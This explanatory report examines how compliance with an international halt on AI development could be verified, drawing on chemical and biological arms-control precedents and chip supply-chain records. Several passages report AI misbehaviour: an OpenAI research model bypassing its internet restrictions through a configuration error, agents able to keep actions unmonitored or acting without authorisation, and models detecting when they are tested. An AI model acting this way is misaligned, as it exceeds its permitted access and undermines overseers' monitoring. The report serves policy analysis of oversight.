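# Verifying compliance with an AI development halt across codebases, algorithms and data centres

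## What an AI halt would forbid, and what has to be checked

An AI development halt is an agreed stop to specified work on more capable AI systems. It usually covers the largest training runs and the research that improves such systems, but not the use of existing systems. No such agreement between governments is in force. Proposals differ over what to forbid and for how long, but under all of them, as in arms control, each party would stop only if it had good reason to believe that the others had stopped too. Verification is the set of methods that give a party this confidence, and a verification authority is the national or international body whose inspectors apply them.

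Companies have already paused parts of their own work for short periods, and one of these pauses shows how a company's announcements can lag behind what it is doing. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those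 22 days, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought that training was still paused.

An outsider could hardly have checked the pause. They would have had to know which models OpenAI counted among its "most capable", which machines had been training them, and what those machines were doing instead. AI companies use similar chips to serve their customers, so a data centre drawing full power would have been consistent with an honest pause. Seeing no new product for 11 days would have been little evidence either way. Employees presumably knew, and invited reviewers might have known more than the public, but there were also limits to what reviewers could confirm. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had since patched every one that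 affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

An earlier OpenAI pause was also worded in a way that would be hard to verify. In August OpenAI described a two-week stop to one kind of training "on our latest models intended for deployment", while its largest planned run stayed on hold and smaller-scale training continued. An inspector can in principle measure the size of a run, but would find it much harder to establish whether the company intends to deploy the result. A halt between rival governments would need rules based on facts that inspectors can measure.

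### What goes into a capable model

AI development produces models. A model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. In its basic form, a program feeds the model examples, measures the error in each output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August, usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights,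 and these are called open-weight models.

A model's capability depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips. It is usually measured against the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so ten chips that are each three times as powerful count as 30 H100-equivalents. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP.

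Data means text, code, images and, increasingly, practice tasks that a computer can grade. Algorithms are the methods used to train and structure the model, and better ones reach the same capability with less compute. This matters for a halt because a developer held to a fixed amount of compute can still make progress by finding better algorithms.

Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, expensive, and made in a small number of factories. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy onto a drive or carry in their heads. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats compute as the main point at which governments could intervene, and controls on research as an addition that may be necessary.

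### One concrete halt

Four months later, members of the same team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, and advocate a halt. They hold that AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could lead to human extinction if developers build it before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that preventing its creation until then is "the only acceptable solution". Many people in the field reject that conclusion. The draft is the running example from here on because it contains numbers an inspector could work with.

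Its rules on training have three tiers:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, training is free.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of training runs, estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model when it was released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper limit is about a twentieth of that. Both limits are examples that negotiators could change.

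Outsiders can't directly observe how much computation a training run uses, so the draft adds a rule about hardware. No one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second on paper, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that. At that rate, 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point where monitoring begins, and around four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A thousand would reach the upper limit in 23 days. Lower-precision arithmetic would perhaps halve these times. The rule mainly keeps clusters that could cross the upper limit within weeks in places where inspectors can watch them.

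The remaining provisions are needed because better algorithms can substitute for compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make any fixed compute limit less effective over time. They would therefore ban "restricted research", which here means research that advances frontier AI or would undermine the verification methods. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Medium-sized training runs would remain legal, but inspectors would check that developers use approved methods, for instance from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

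The United States and China would lead the arrangement through an Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate the checks, and each could also run its own independent verification. Punishments would begin with sanctions and visa bans and could escalate to actively disrupting a forbidden project. The halt would last until the danger had passed, which the team expects could take decades, and verification would have to keep working for that long.

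Under this plan, existing chips would stay in use, running existing models. This shortens the breakout time, meaning the time a violator needs to get from first breaking the rules to the forbidden result. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. Barnett and colleagues describe a different rule, a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rivals could verify it comparatively easily because chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and because satellite images and electricity use can show that one has shut down. However, existing chips could still be used for training. The draft treaty permits more of the economically valuable uses of AI than a general shutdown of chips would, but it requires continuing inspection to distinguish allowed uses from forbidden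 ones on the same hardware.

The team judged that its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect in late 2025. A year has passed since then, and by the team's reasoning, delay makes the job harder because chips spread and methods improve.

### Where the politics stands

Scher and colleagues also conceded that there was no political will for such an agreement. There is more talk of slowing down now. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed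 a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, and neither it nor the earlier letter, proposals and pledges commit anyone to a halt.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury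 Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

The most specific result by late November came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that both had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone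 would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the military use of AI and does not restrict its development.

The signals on development itself are mixed. Trump said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but at the same summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That week his administration tightened the rules on Chinese access to American chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Several prominent Chinese experts also oppose a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, argued at a forum in Hong Kong for restricting only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs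 a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation.

### From a ban to claims that someone can check

An inspector cannot test a claim as broad as "China has stopped" or "the United States has stopped". It has to be split into narrower claims, each with its own kind of evidence. The table splits the draft treaty this way and adds the grades that Barnett and colleagues gave some of the relevant tools in July 2025. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

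| Subject | Claim to check | Readiness of some tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The AI chips that factories have made are where their owners report them to be | Tracking shipments: high. Location tracking built into chips: low |
| Data centres | No cluster above 16 H100-equivalents operates outside monitored sites, and no monitored site runs forbidden training | Inspections and controls at the site: high. Controls built into chips or software: low |
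| Code | Permitted training runs use approved methods only | Auditors inside companies: medium. AI systems as auditors: low |
| Research | Nobody is developing forbidden algorithms | Tracking key researchers: high. Defining the forbidden research, and monitoring researchers' work: medium |
| Released models | Nobody trains a released model beyond the limits, and no new model with dangerous abilities becomes public | Limits on new releases: high. Models that resist further training: low |

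The team stresses that the grades are preliminary, and they cover only technology. Espionage and whistleblowers both rate "high" because neither requires a new invention, but a spy or whistleblower may not turn up where one is needed. Tracking researchers also rates "high", though a free society might well resist it more than any other measure.

Some of these claims are also much easier to establish than others. Inspectors can count the chips in a hall and compare the total with the owner's report. It is harder to establish that no hidden cluster exists, because the evidence is always a search that found nothing, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a cluster if there was one. Claims about code and research are harder still, because someone has to judge what a piece of work is for.

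The claims also depend on one another. Even perfect monitoring of every declared data centre (one reported to the verification authority and open to its checks) would prove little if many chips were missing from the count. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding the chips that already exist rather than relying on owners to report them. They expect that each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding some. Their search methods include purchase records, power consumption, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site that another state suspects.

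### Who might break the rules

The amount of evidence needed depends on who might be cheating. A secret state project, a known company and a small independent group differ enough to consider separately.

A government that has signed the agreement could run a secret AI project. It has money, land, guarded sites and the power to punish employees who talk, and it can cite national security to keep inspectors out. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but could appear as governments grasp what is at stake. The size of such a project could expose it. To gain much over its rivals, the government would need thousands of chips, the electricity to run them, and specialists whose absence from their usual work others might notice. Foreign intelligence services would be looking for all of these.

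A known AI company would already have its chips, engineers, code and data centres in place when the halt began, and their locations would be well known. It could violate the halt without building anything in secret, by doing forbidden work at a declared site and recording it as something permitted. But inspectors could enter the site, compare records and interview a large staff, any of whom might report the violation. Much would depend on whether the company's home government helped the inspectors or shielded the company.

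A company might also break the rules without meaning to. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI could have allowed AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A sincere declaration from a company's management is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it would be in an industry where only people operate the equipment.

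A small independent group, say a few researchers with private money, would find it hard to train a very large model from scratch. If it uses no more than 16 H100-equivalents and stays below 10^22 FLOP, it breaks none of the rules on hardware or training. It can still look for better algorithms, test them on a small scale, perhaps starting from a model that others have already released, and share what it finds. Chip counts and satellite images would not reveal this work. The group's own models might remain weak, but someone with more chips could use a good method it found to undo part of the halt. For this kind of violation, Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and on their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

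## How chemical production is tracked, and why AI research is harder to track

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have checked that the chemical industry does not also make weapons. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. Making these weapons takes much the same equipment and ingredients as making pesticides, plastics, inks and medicines. Inspectors under an AI halt would share this difficulty, because the forbidden activity would also use much of what a large legal industry needs.

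Under the ban, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a peaceful or protective purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Inspectors can't observe purposes, so the negotiators added lists of chemicals and amounts that inspectors can check.

### Lists, thresholds and inspections

The treaty has three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare (UK government guidance for companies, 2016). A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals, because the plants that make them could switch to making more dangerous ones. The thresholds below come from the treaty's Verification Annex, as printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. A precursor is an ingredient that someone could use to make a weapon.

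| Category | Examples | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and other agents with few peaceful uses | 100 g per laboratory for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
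| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 chemicals are effectively banned, with narrow exceptions. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and must make them mainly in a single small facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. Chemicals in the other categories are traded normally, and the OPCW tracks them through declarations and inspections.

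Within 90 days of the end of each year, every state reports what its plants did, and before the next year starts it sends a forecast for the scheduled chemicals. A Schedule 2 plant reports how much of each chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose. The duty to report starts at a tenth of the amount that makes the plant subject to inspection (UK government, 2025). The OPCW therefore learns of many plants before they are large enough to inspect.

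Inspectors make routine visits to check whether the declaration is true. At a Schedule 2 plant, they give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They examine the places where ingredients arrive, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the control equipment, the waste tanks and the records. At Schedule 3 plants and ordinary chemical plants, they give five days' notice, stay for one day and see the records only if the host state agrees that this would help.

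The OPCW (2025) reported 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2024: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants and 137 at plants making unlisted chemicals. That year it carried out its 500th industry inspection in China, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. China therefore has a precedent of routinely admitting foreign inspectors to commercial plants. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports restoring the yearly total to 241.

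By design, the treaty requires few inspections of lower-risk sites. Each year, a state must accept at most 20 visits to its Schedule 3 and ordinary plants, or three plus 5% of the declared sites if that is lower. A state with 200 such sites would receive at most 13 visits a year, and an average site would go about 15 years between visits. With 1,000 sites, the cap is 20 visits and the average gap is 50 years. The OPCW picks the sites partly at random, so a manager can't know in which year a site will be inspected.

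Inspectors may also take samples, mainly to check for listed chemicals that a plant failed to declare. Their usual instrument separates a mixture into its components, breaks their molecules into fragments, and weighs the fragments. Every substance gives a characteristic pattern, which the inspectors compare with a database. They can set the software to report only matches with relevant chemicals, which keeps the company's other recipes secret. If doubts remain, a laboratory elsewhere can repeat the analysis. In 2024, for example, two laboratories analysed samples that Ukraine had collected after a reported chemical incident, and their results indicated the riot control agent CS.

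These procedures apply to sites that a state has declared. For any other site, a member state can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state cannot refuse. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. After the team lands, the state has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site, and if the two sides disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. In the slowest case, five days pass between the warning and the start of the search. In the meantime, the inspectors may log and photograph every vehicle that leaves.

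No state has ever requested a challenge inspection (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). This is probably partly because requesting one means publicly accusing another government, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government determined to hide something.

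### Looking for the missing tonnes

A material balance is an account in which everything that came in must equal everything that went out, was used up or is still there. Suppose a plant makes a solvent listed in Schedule 2. It declares that last year it used 500 tonnes of the solvent's main ingredient, made 400 tonnes of solvent and sold 370. It started the year with 20 tonnes of solvent in its tanks and finished with 50. The solvent figures balance, since 20 + 400 and 370 + 50 both come to 420.

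The inspectors then use the plant's design and the records of earlier batches to work out that 500 tonnes of the ingredient should have yielded about 450 tonnes of solvent. The plant has declared 50 tonnes less.

Chemical reactions conserve mass, so the missing material is either still on the site or has left it, and inspectors have a limited number of places to check. If the process ran badly, the unused ingredient should have ended up in the waste, and the waste contractor will have receipts. If the plant never used some of the ingredient, it should still be in a tank. If a meter is faulty, inspectors will find out when they test it. If the plant sold more than it declared, its customers will have the solvent or a record of it. A manager who wanted to hide the 50 tonnes could falsify the delivery records, but these would then disagree with the supplier's books. Hiding a physical material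 therefore requires several companies, and sometimes two governments, to give the same false account.

Measurement error limits what a material balance can detect. If inspectors can estimate a plant's output only to within 1%, the expected 450 tonnes is uncertain by 4.5 tonnes, and a diversion of two tonnes would not stand out. This precision is often enough to detect a military programme. The eight states that have admitted to having chemical weapons declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes, so a secret programme on a comparable scale would leave a large gap. A material balance could not detect the loss of the few grams an assassin needs.

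In practice, the OPCW's accounts are also looser than this example. A Schedule 3 producer reports its output only as a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, so it could raise output from 20,000 tonnes to 90,000 without changing its declaration. The exports that one state declares also often differ from the imports that the other declares. According to a WTO publication on export rules, the OPCW's member states agreed on a common meaning of "import" in 2008 partly to reduce these mismatches. Nuclear inspectors, who track much smaller amounts of much more dangerous material, try to account for it far more precisely.

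### Five conditions, tested on AI

The search for the missing tonnes relies on five conditions: the negotiators could name the substances that matter, a dangerous quantity is bulky, mass is conserved, the material comes from plants that inspectors can identify, and a laboratory can recognise the forbidden substance. The table applies these conditions to the main ingredients of AI development.

| Condition | AI chips | Weights | Code | Ideas |
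|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list can name it | Yes, by model or performance | Known models only | Approved code, yes; forbidden code, only by describing it | Only by describing them |
| A dangerous amount is bulky | Thousands fill a hall; 16 fit in a cabinet | No | No | No |
| Taking some leaves a gap | Yes | No | No | No |
| It comes from identifiable plants | Yes, a few factories | Large models come from large data centres, but copies can be anywhere | No | No |
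| A test recognises it | Yes, but not what the chip has been computing | Partly, by measuring what the model can do | No | No |

Chips do well on most of these criteria. They are easier to account for than chemicals because inspectors can count them one by one and record their serial numbers, while the amount of solvent in a tank can only be measured approximately. If a company received 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,900, 100 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The weakness of tracking chips is that a chip, unlike a barrel of nerve agent, is dangerous only because of what someone runs on it.

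Copying model weights or code leaves the owner's stock unchanged, so an inventory check that would reveal a stolen chip would miss a copied file. The company's computers may have logged the copying, but someone can switch off or edit the log, and there is no missing mass to show that it is wrong. Ideas may spread without any log at all, as when one researcher explains a training method to another over dinner.

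It is also hard to prove that an AI model has been destroyed. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, because the agents were in known containers and inspectors could watch them being destroyed. An inspector could watch a company erase a model's weights, but would not learn whether copies existed elsewhere.

The lack of a test for forbidden research is an even more serious problem. A laboratory can identify sarin by its molecular structure without considering who made it or why, but the same code can serve different purposes. If an engineer finds a way to run a model with half the memory, the change might make a customer service chatbot cheaper, and it might also allow a larger training run on the same chips. Competent people could disagree about whether the work advances frontier AI. Scher leaves open which research a halt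 should forbid, and he warns that the effects of a piece of research are inherently difficult to predict.

Evaluators can partly test for forbidden research by measuring what finished models do. A model more capable than the permitted methods and compute should allow would be a reason to suspect a violation. But Scher points out that researchers have no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into it, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. He concludes that a surprising score can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation.

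Chemical work also leaves traces that computation does not. When a state converts a former weapons factory to civilian use, inspectors can enter it at any time for the next ten years and take samples. They look for the banned agents, their by-products and the substances they decay into. Once another program has overwritten a chip's working memory, examining the chip won't reveal what it was computing last month, so inspectors would need a trustworthy record made at the time.

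The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection would be much weaker if an AI treaty simply copied it. Five days is a short time to dismantle a chemical plant and clean its pipes well enough that laboratory tests find nothing, but it is ample time to delete files. Watching the vehicles at the gate would not stop someone from sending a copy over a network. The Convention also allows the host to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment and logging off computers before the inspectors come in. This is a reasonable concession at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes, but in an AI laboratory most of the evidence would be on the computers.

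A difference that matters more to a halt than any of these is that the Convention hardly tries to track research. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare this work or accept routine inspections of it. The negotiators could accept this gap because an army needs tonnes, and making tonnes requires a plant that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. The draft AI treaty, by contrast, would prohibit the research itself, even if nobody ever used the result.

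It therefore matters how far AI research has an equivalent of the step from grams to tonnes. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at a larger scale. Scher also cites a study which found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the size of the training run. Ideas of this kind need a large run, which inspectors watching the large data centres have a chance to catch. Other ideas need very little hardware from start to finish, so no stage of the work is visible to inspectors in this way.

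### Where chemical tracking has failed

The chemical system has a mixed record, even though chemical production is easier to track than AI research. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile that other states then removed and destroyed. The OPCW's experts soon found inconsistencies in the declaration. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist* reports that ten years later they still held that it could not "be considered accurate and complete". At that briefing, in December 2023, Russia's delegate maintained that Syria had done everything required of it.

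Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. The head of the OPCW said in July 2025 there was "no doubt" that the old government had continuously tried, and failed, to mislead the inspectors about the extent of its programme (OPCW (2025)). Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Late in 2025, the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* still described the quantities and locations of the undeclared agents as unknown.

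In May 2026 the inspectors discovered a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons with the help of Syria's new government, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The Syrian state news agency, SANA (2026), adds that the bombs were among the weapons found in May and that Syria had since declared them.

The inspectors were right to distrust Syria's account, but for a decade their distrust did not lead them to the bombs. After the government changed, Syria handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped the inspectors interview witnesses, and people who had worked on the programme came forward. The OPCW (2026) describes preparations to visit one location where some of the undeclared items might count as chemical weapons. The preparations were based on information that the old government's own chemical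 weapons experts had shared in August 2025.

A material balance works only if the opening figure is correct, and Syria's was false. An AI halt could have the same problem if a state left chips out of its first declaration.

The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed, show that the Convention's schedules can omit known weapons for years. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but the schedules did not include these agents when the Convention came into force. In 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury, and Dawn Sturgess later died. Britain holds Russia responsible for this and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok in 2020, most recently in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia denies both. After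 the Salisbury attack, the member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020, more than 25 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before the lists included it, because the ban covers any toxic chemical with a hostile purpose. But there was no duty to declare it by name. Chemists rarely invent a new class of nerve agent, so a list that takes decades to update can still cover most of the important chemicals. AI researchers publish new training methods every week, so a list of forbidden methods would be out of date almost immediately. This is a good argument for listing the allowed methods instead, as the draft treaty does.

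### Where AI is easier to track

Chemical inspectors have to cover an enormous industry, because many ordinary plants could be converted to make weapons. That is why more than two thirds of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2024 were at plants making chemicals that aren't on any of its lists. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer places. Scher describes a "small handful" of companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, and these companies know a good deal about what they make for their customers. No one can make advanced chips with the ordinary industrial equipment that a country could use to set up a small chemical plant.

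So the largest AI training runs might be easier to police than chemical production. This advantage is strongest for new chips, since anyone who already has enough hardware doesn't need to buy more, and it is weaker for smaller projects.

Scher judges that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. He nevertheless takes several tools from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including staff interviews, compulsory records and short-notice inspections. These tools rely on people and documents rather than the conservation of mass, so they can fail if the violator silences witnesses or deletes files.

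### Biology as the closer parallel

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, covers work that is more like AI research than chemical production is. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no body like the OPCW to carry out inspections. States have agreed to exchange yearly reports on relevant laboratories and activities, but many don't send them, and no international inspector checks the ones that arrive.

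Part of the reason is that microbes multiply. A sample too small for anyone to notice it missing can grow into a large batch, so an inspector can learn little about what came out from a record of what went in. Weights and code are similar in this respect. The equipment also has both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, according to an essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks.

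The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with a staff in the tens of thousands. The programme stayed largely hidden for more than a decade behind laboratories that also did legitimate work. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

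Governments did try to add inspections, negotiating from 1994 to 2001 (Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, in a magazine of the Indian defence institute IDSA, 2024), but the talks failed after the United States rejected the draft. According to the War on the Rocks essay, the main disputes were about commercial secrets, research into defences against biological attack, and export controls. Each has a counterpart in AI, where companies guard their training methods, armed forces use AI for defence, and the United States restricts sales of chips to China.

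Verifying a halt on AI research would be harder than verifying a ban on biological weapons in some ways and easier in others. Biologists can identify anthrax in a sample with a genetic test, so inspectors could recognise at least some of the forbidden material, but no such test exists for forbidden AI research. The largest AI systems do need huge data centres, whereas a biological weapons programme can be dangerous without anything so conspicuous. A halt on AI research would also go further than either the chemical or the biological weapons treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans weapons from the development stage onward but doesn't ban research itself.

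The War on the Rocks essay draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a military technology from its civilian version, and how deeply it is embedded in the civilian economy. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to distinguish and separate from industry, while biotechnology is hard to distinguish and part of ordinary industry. According to the essay, the computing clusters used for advanced AI fall between these cases. A cluster is a large installation with a visible power supply, but the same machines may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The essay is about monitoring compute. Research that needs little compute would be closer to biotechnology, or even harder to monitor.

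The essay accepts older arms control treaties as a source of methods for thinking about inspection, but it also doubts that the strategic situation with AI is similar. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could escape the other's weapons. A country that believed winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly would have much less reason to accept limits, however good the inspectors were. The essay's example is therefore a milder agreement than a halt, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and continue developing AI.

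The essay's other doubt concerns secrecy. A chemical inspector's instrument can show whether a listed substance is present and reveal nothing else. To check a training run, an inspector might want to know how many chips a company has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. That would also reveal how the company works and how quickly its country could mobilise computing power. Inspectors would need a way to learn whether the company is complying without learning the rest, and the essay calls it "conjecture" whether anyone could do this reliably against a rival state. Scher is somewhat more hopeful, since he thinks automated code reviews could report violations without showing inspectors the proprietary details. He also says it remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research.

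## Counting AI chips and declared data centres

The first practical job under a halt would be to count the AI chips and record who holds them and where they are. Inspectors would enter each chip and each declared data centre in a register, then test the register with a material balance like the one for the solvent plant. The number of chips that inspectors find should equal the number the country held at the start, plus those it made or imported, minus those it exported or destroyed.

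*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends basing this inventory on chips rather than data centres. The most advanced AI chips all come from fewer than 20 factories, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. A developer might also split a forbidden training run between several sites that each look too small to matter.

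### From the factory to the data centre

Several companies handle an AI chip before it is first used, and each keeps its own business records. In the table, a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, and packaging means joining a finished chip to its memory.

| Stage | Main companies | Records they hold | What inspectors can compare them with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced type | Buyer and service history of each machine | Machines present in declared factories |
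| Chip factories | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Wafers processed, working chips per wafer, customers | Customers' orders and the capacity of the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each buyer | Number of AI chips packaged |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist contractors | Units received, passed and scrapped | Factory output and serial numbers |
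| Servers | Supermicro, Dell, HPE, Lenovo | Chips received, servers built, delivery addresses | Chip designers' sales |
| Distribution and resale | Many small and large traders | Invoices, customs and shipping papers | Server makers' sales and buyers' declarations |
| Buyers | Cloud companies, AI developers, universities, governments | Asset lists, installation and repair logs | A physical count |

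Suppose a packaging plant reports that it finished 100,000 H100s in a month. Each H100 carries five stacks of memory, so the plant needed 500,000 stacks. If the memory makers' books show that they delivered 550,000, and the extra stacks are not in storage or scrap, the plant may have made as many as 10,000 unreported chips. To hide them, the plant would need a memory maker, probably in another country, to falsify its books too.

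Scher and Thiergart think tracking lithography machines and other critical components could probably prevent secret chip production for years. To find chips that already exist, Scher and colleagues would start with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors. They expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. Foreign inspectors would check only samples of these records, so they would not see most of the companies' commercial secrets.

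A factory can record the correct number of chips but the wrong customer. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but its records listed the front companies as the customers instead of Huawei.

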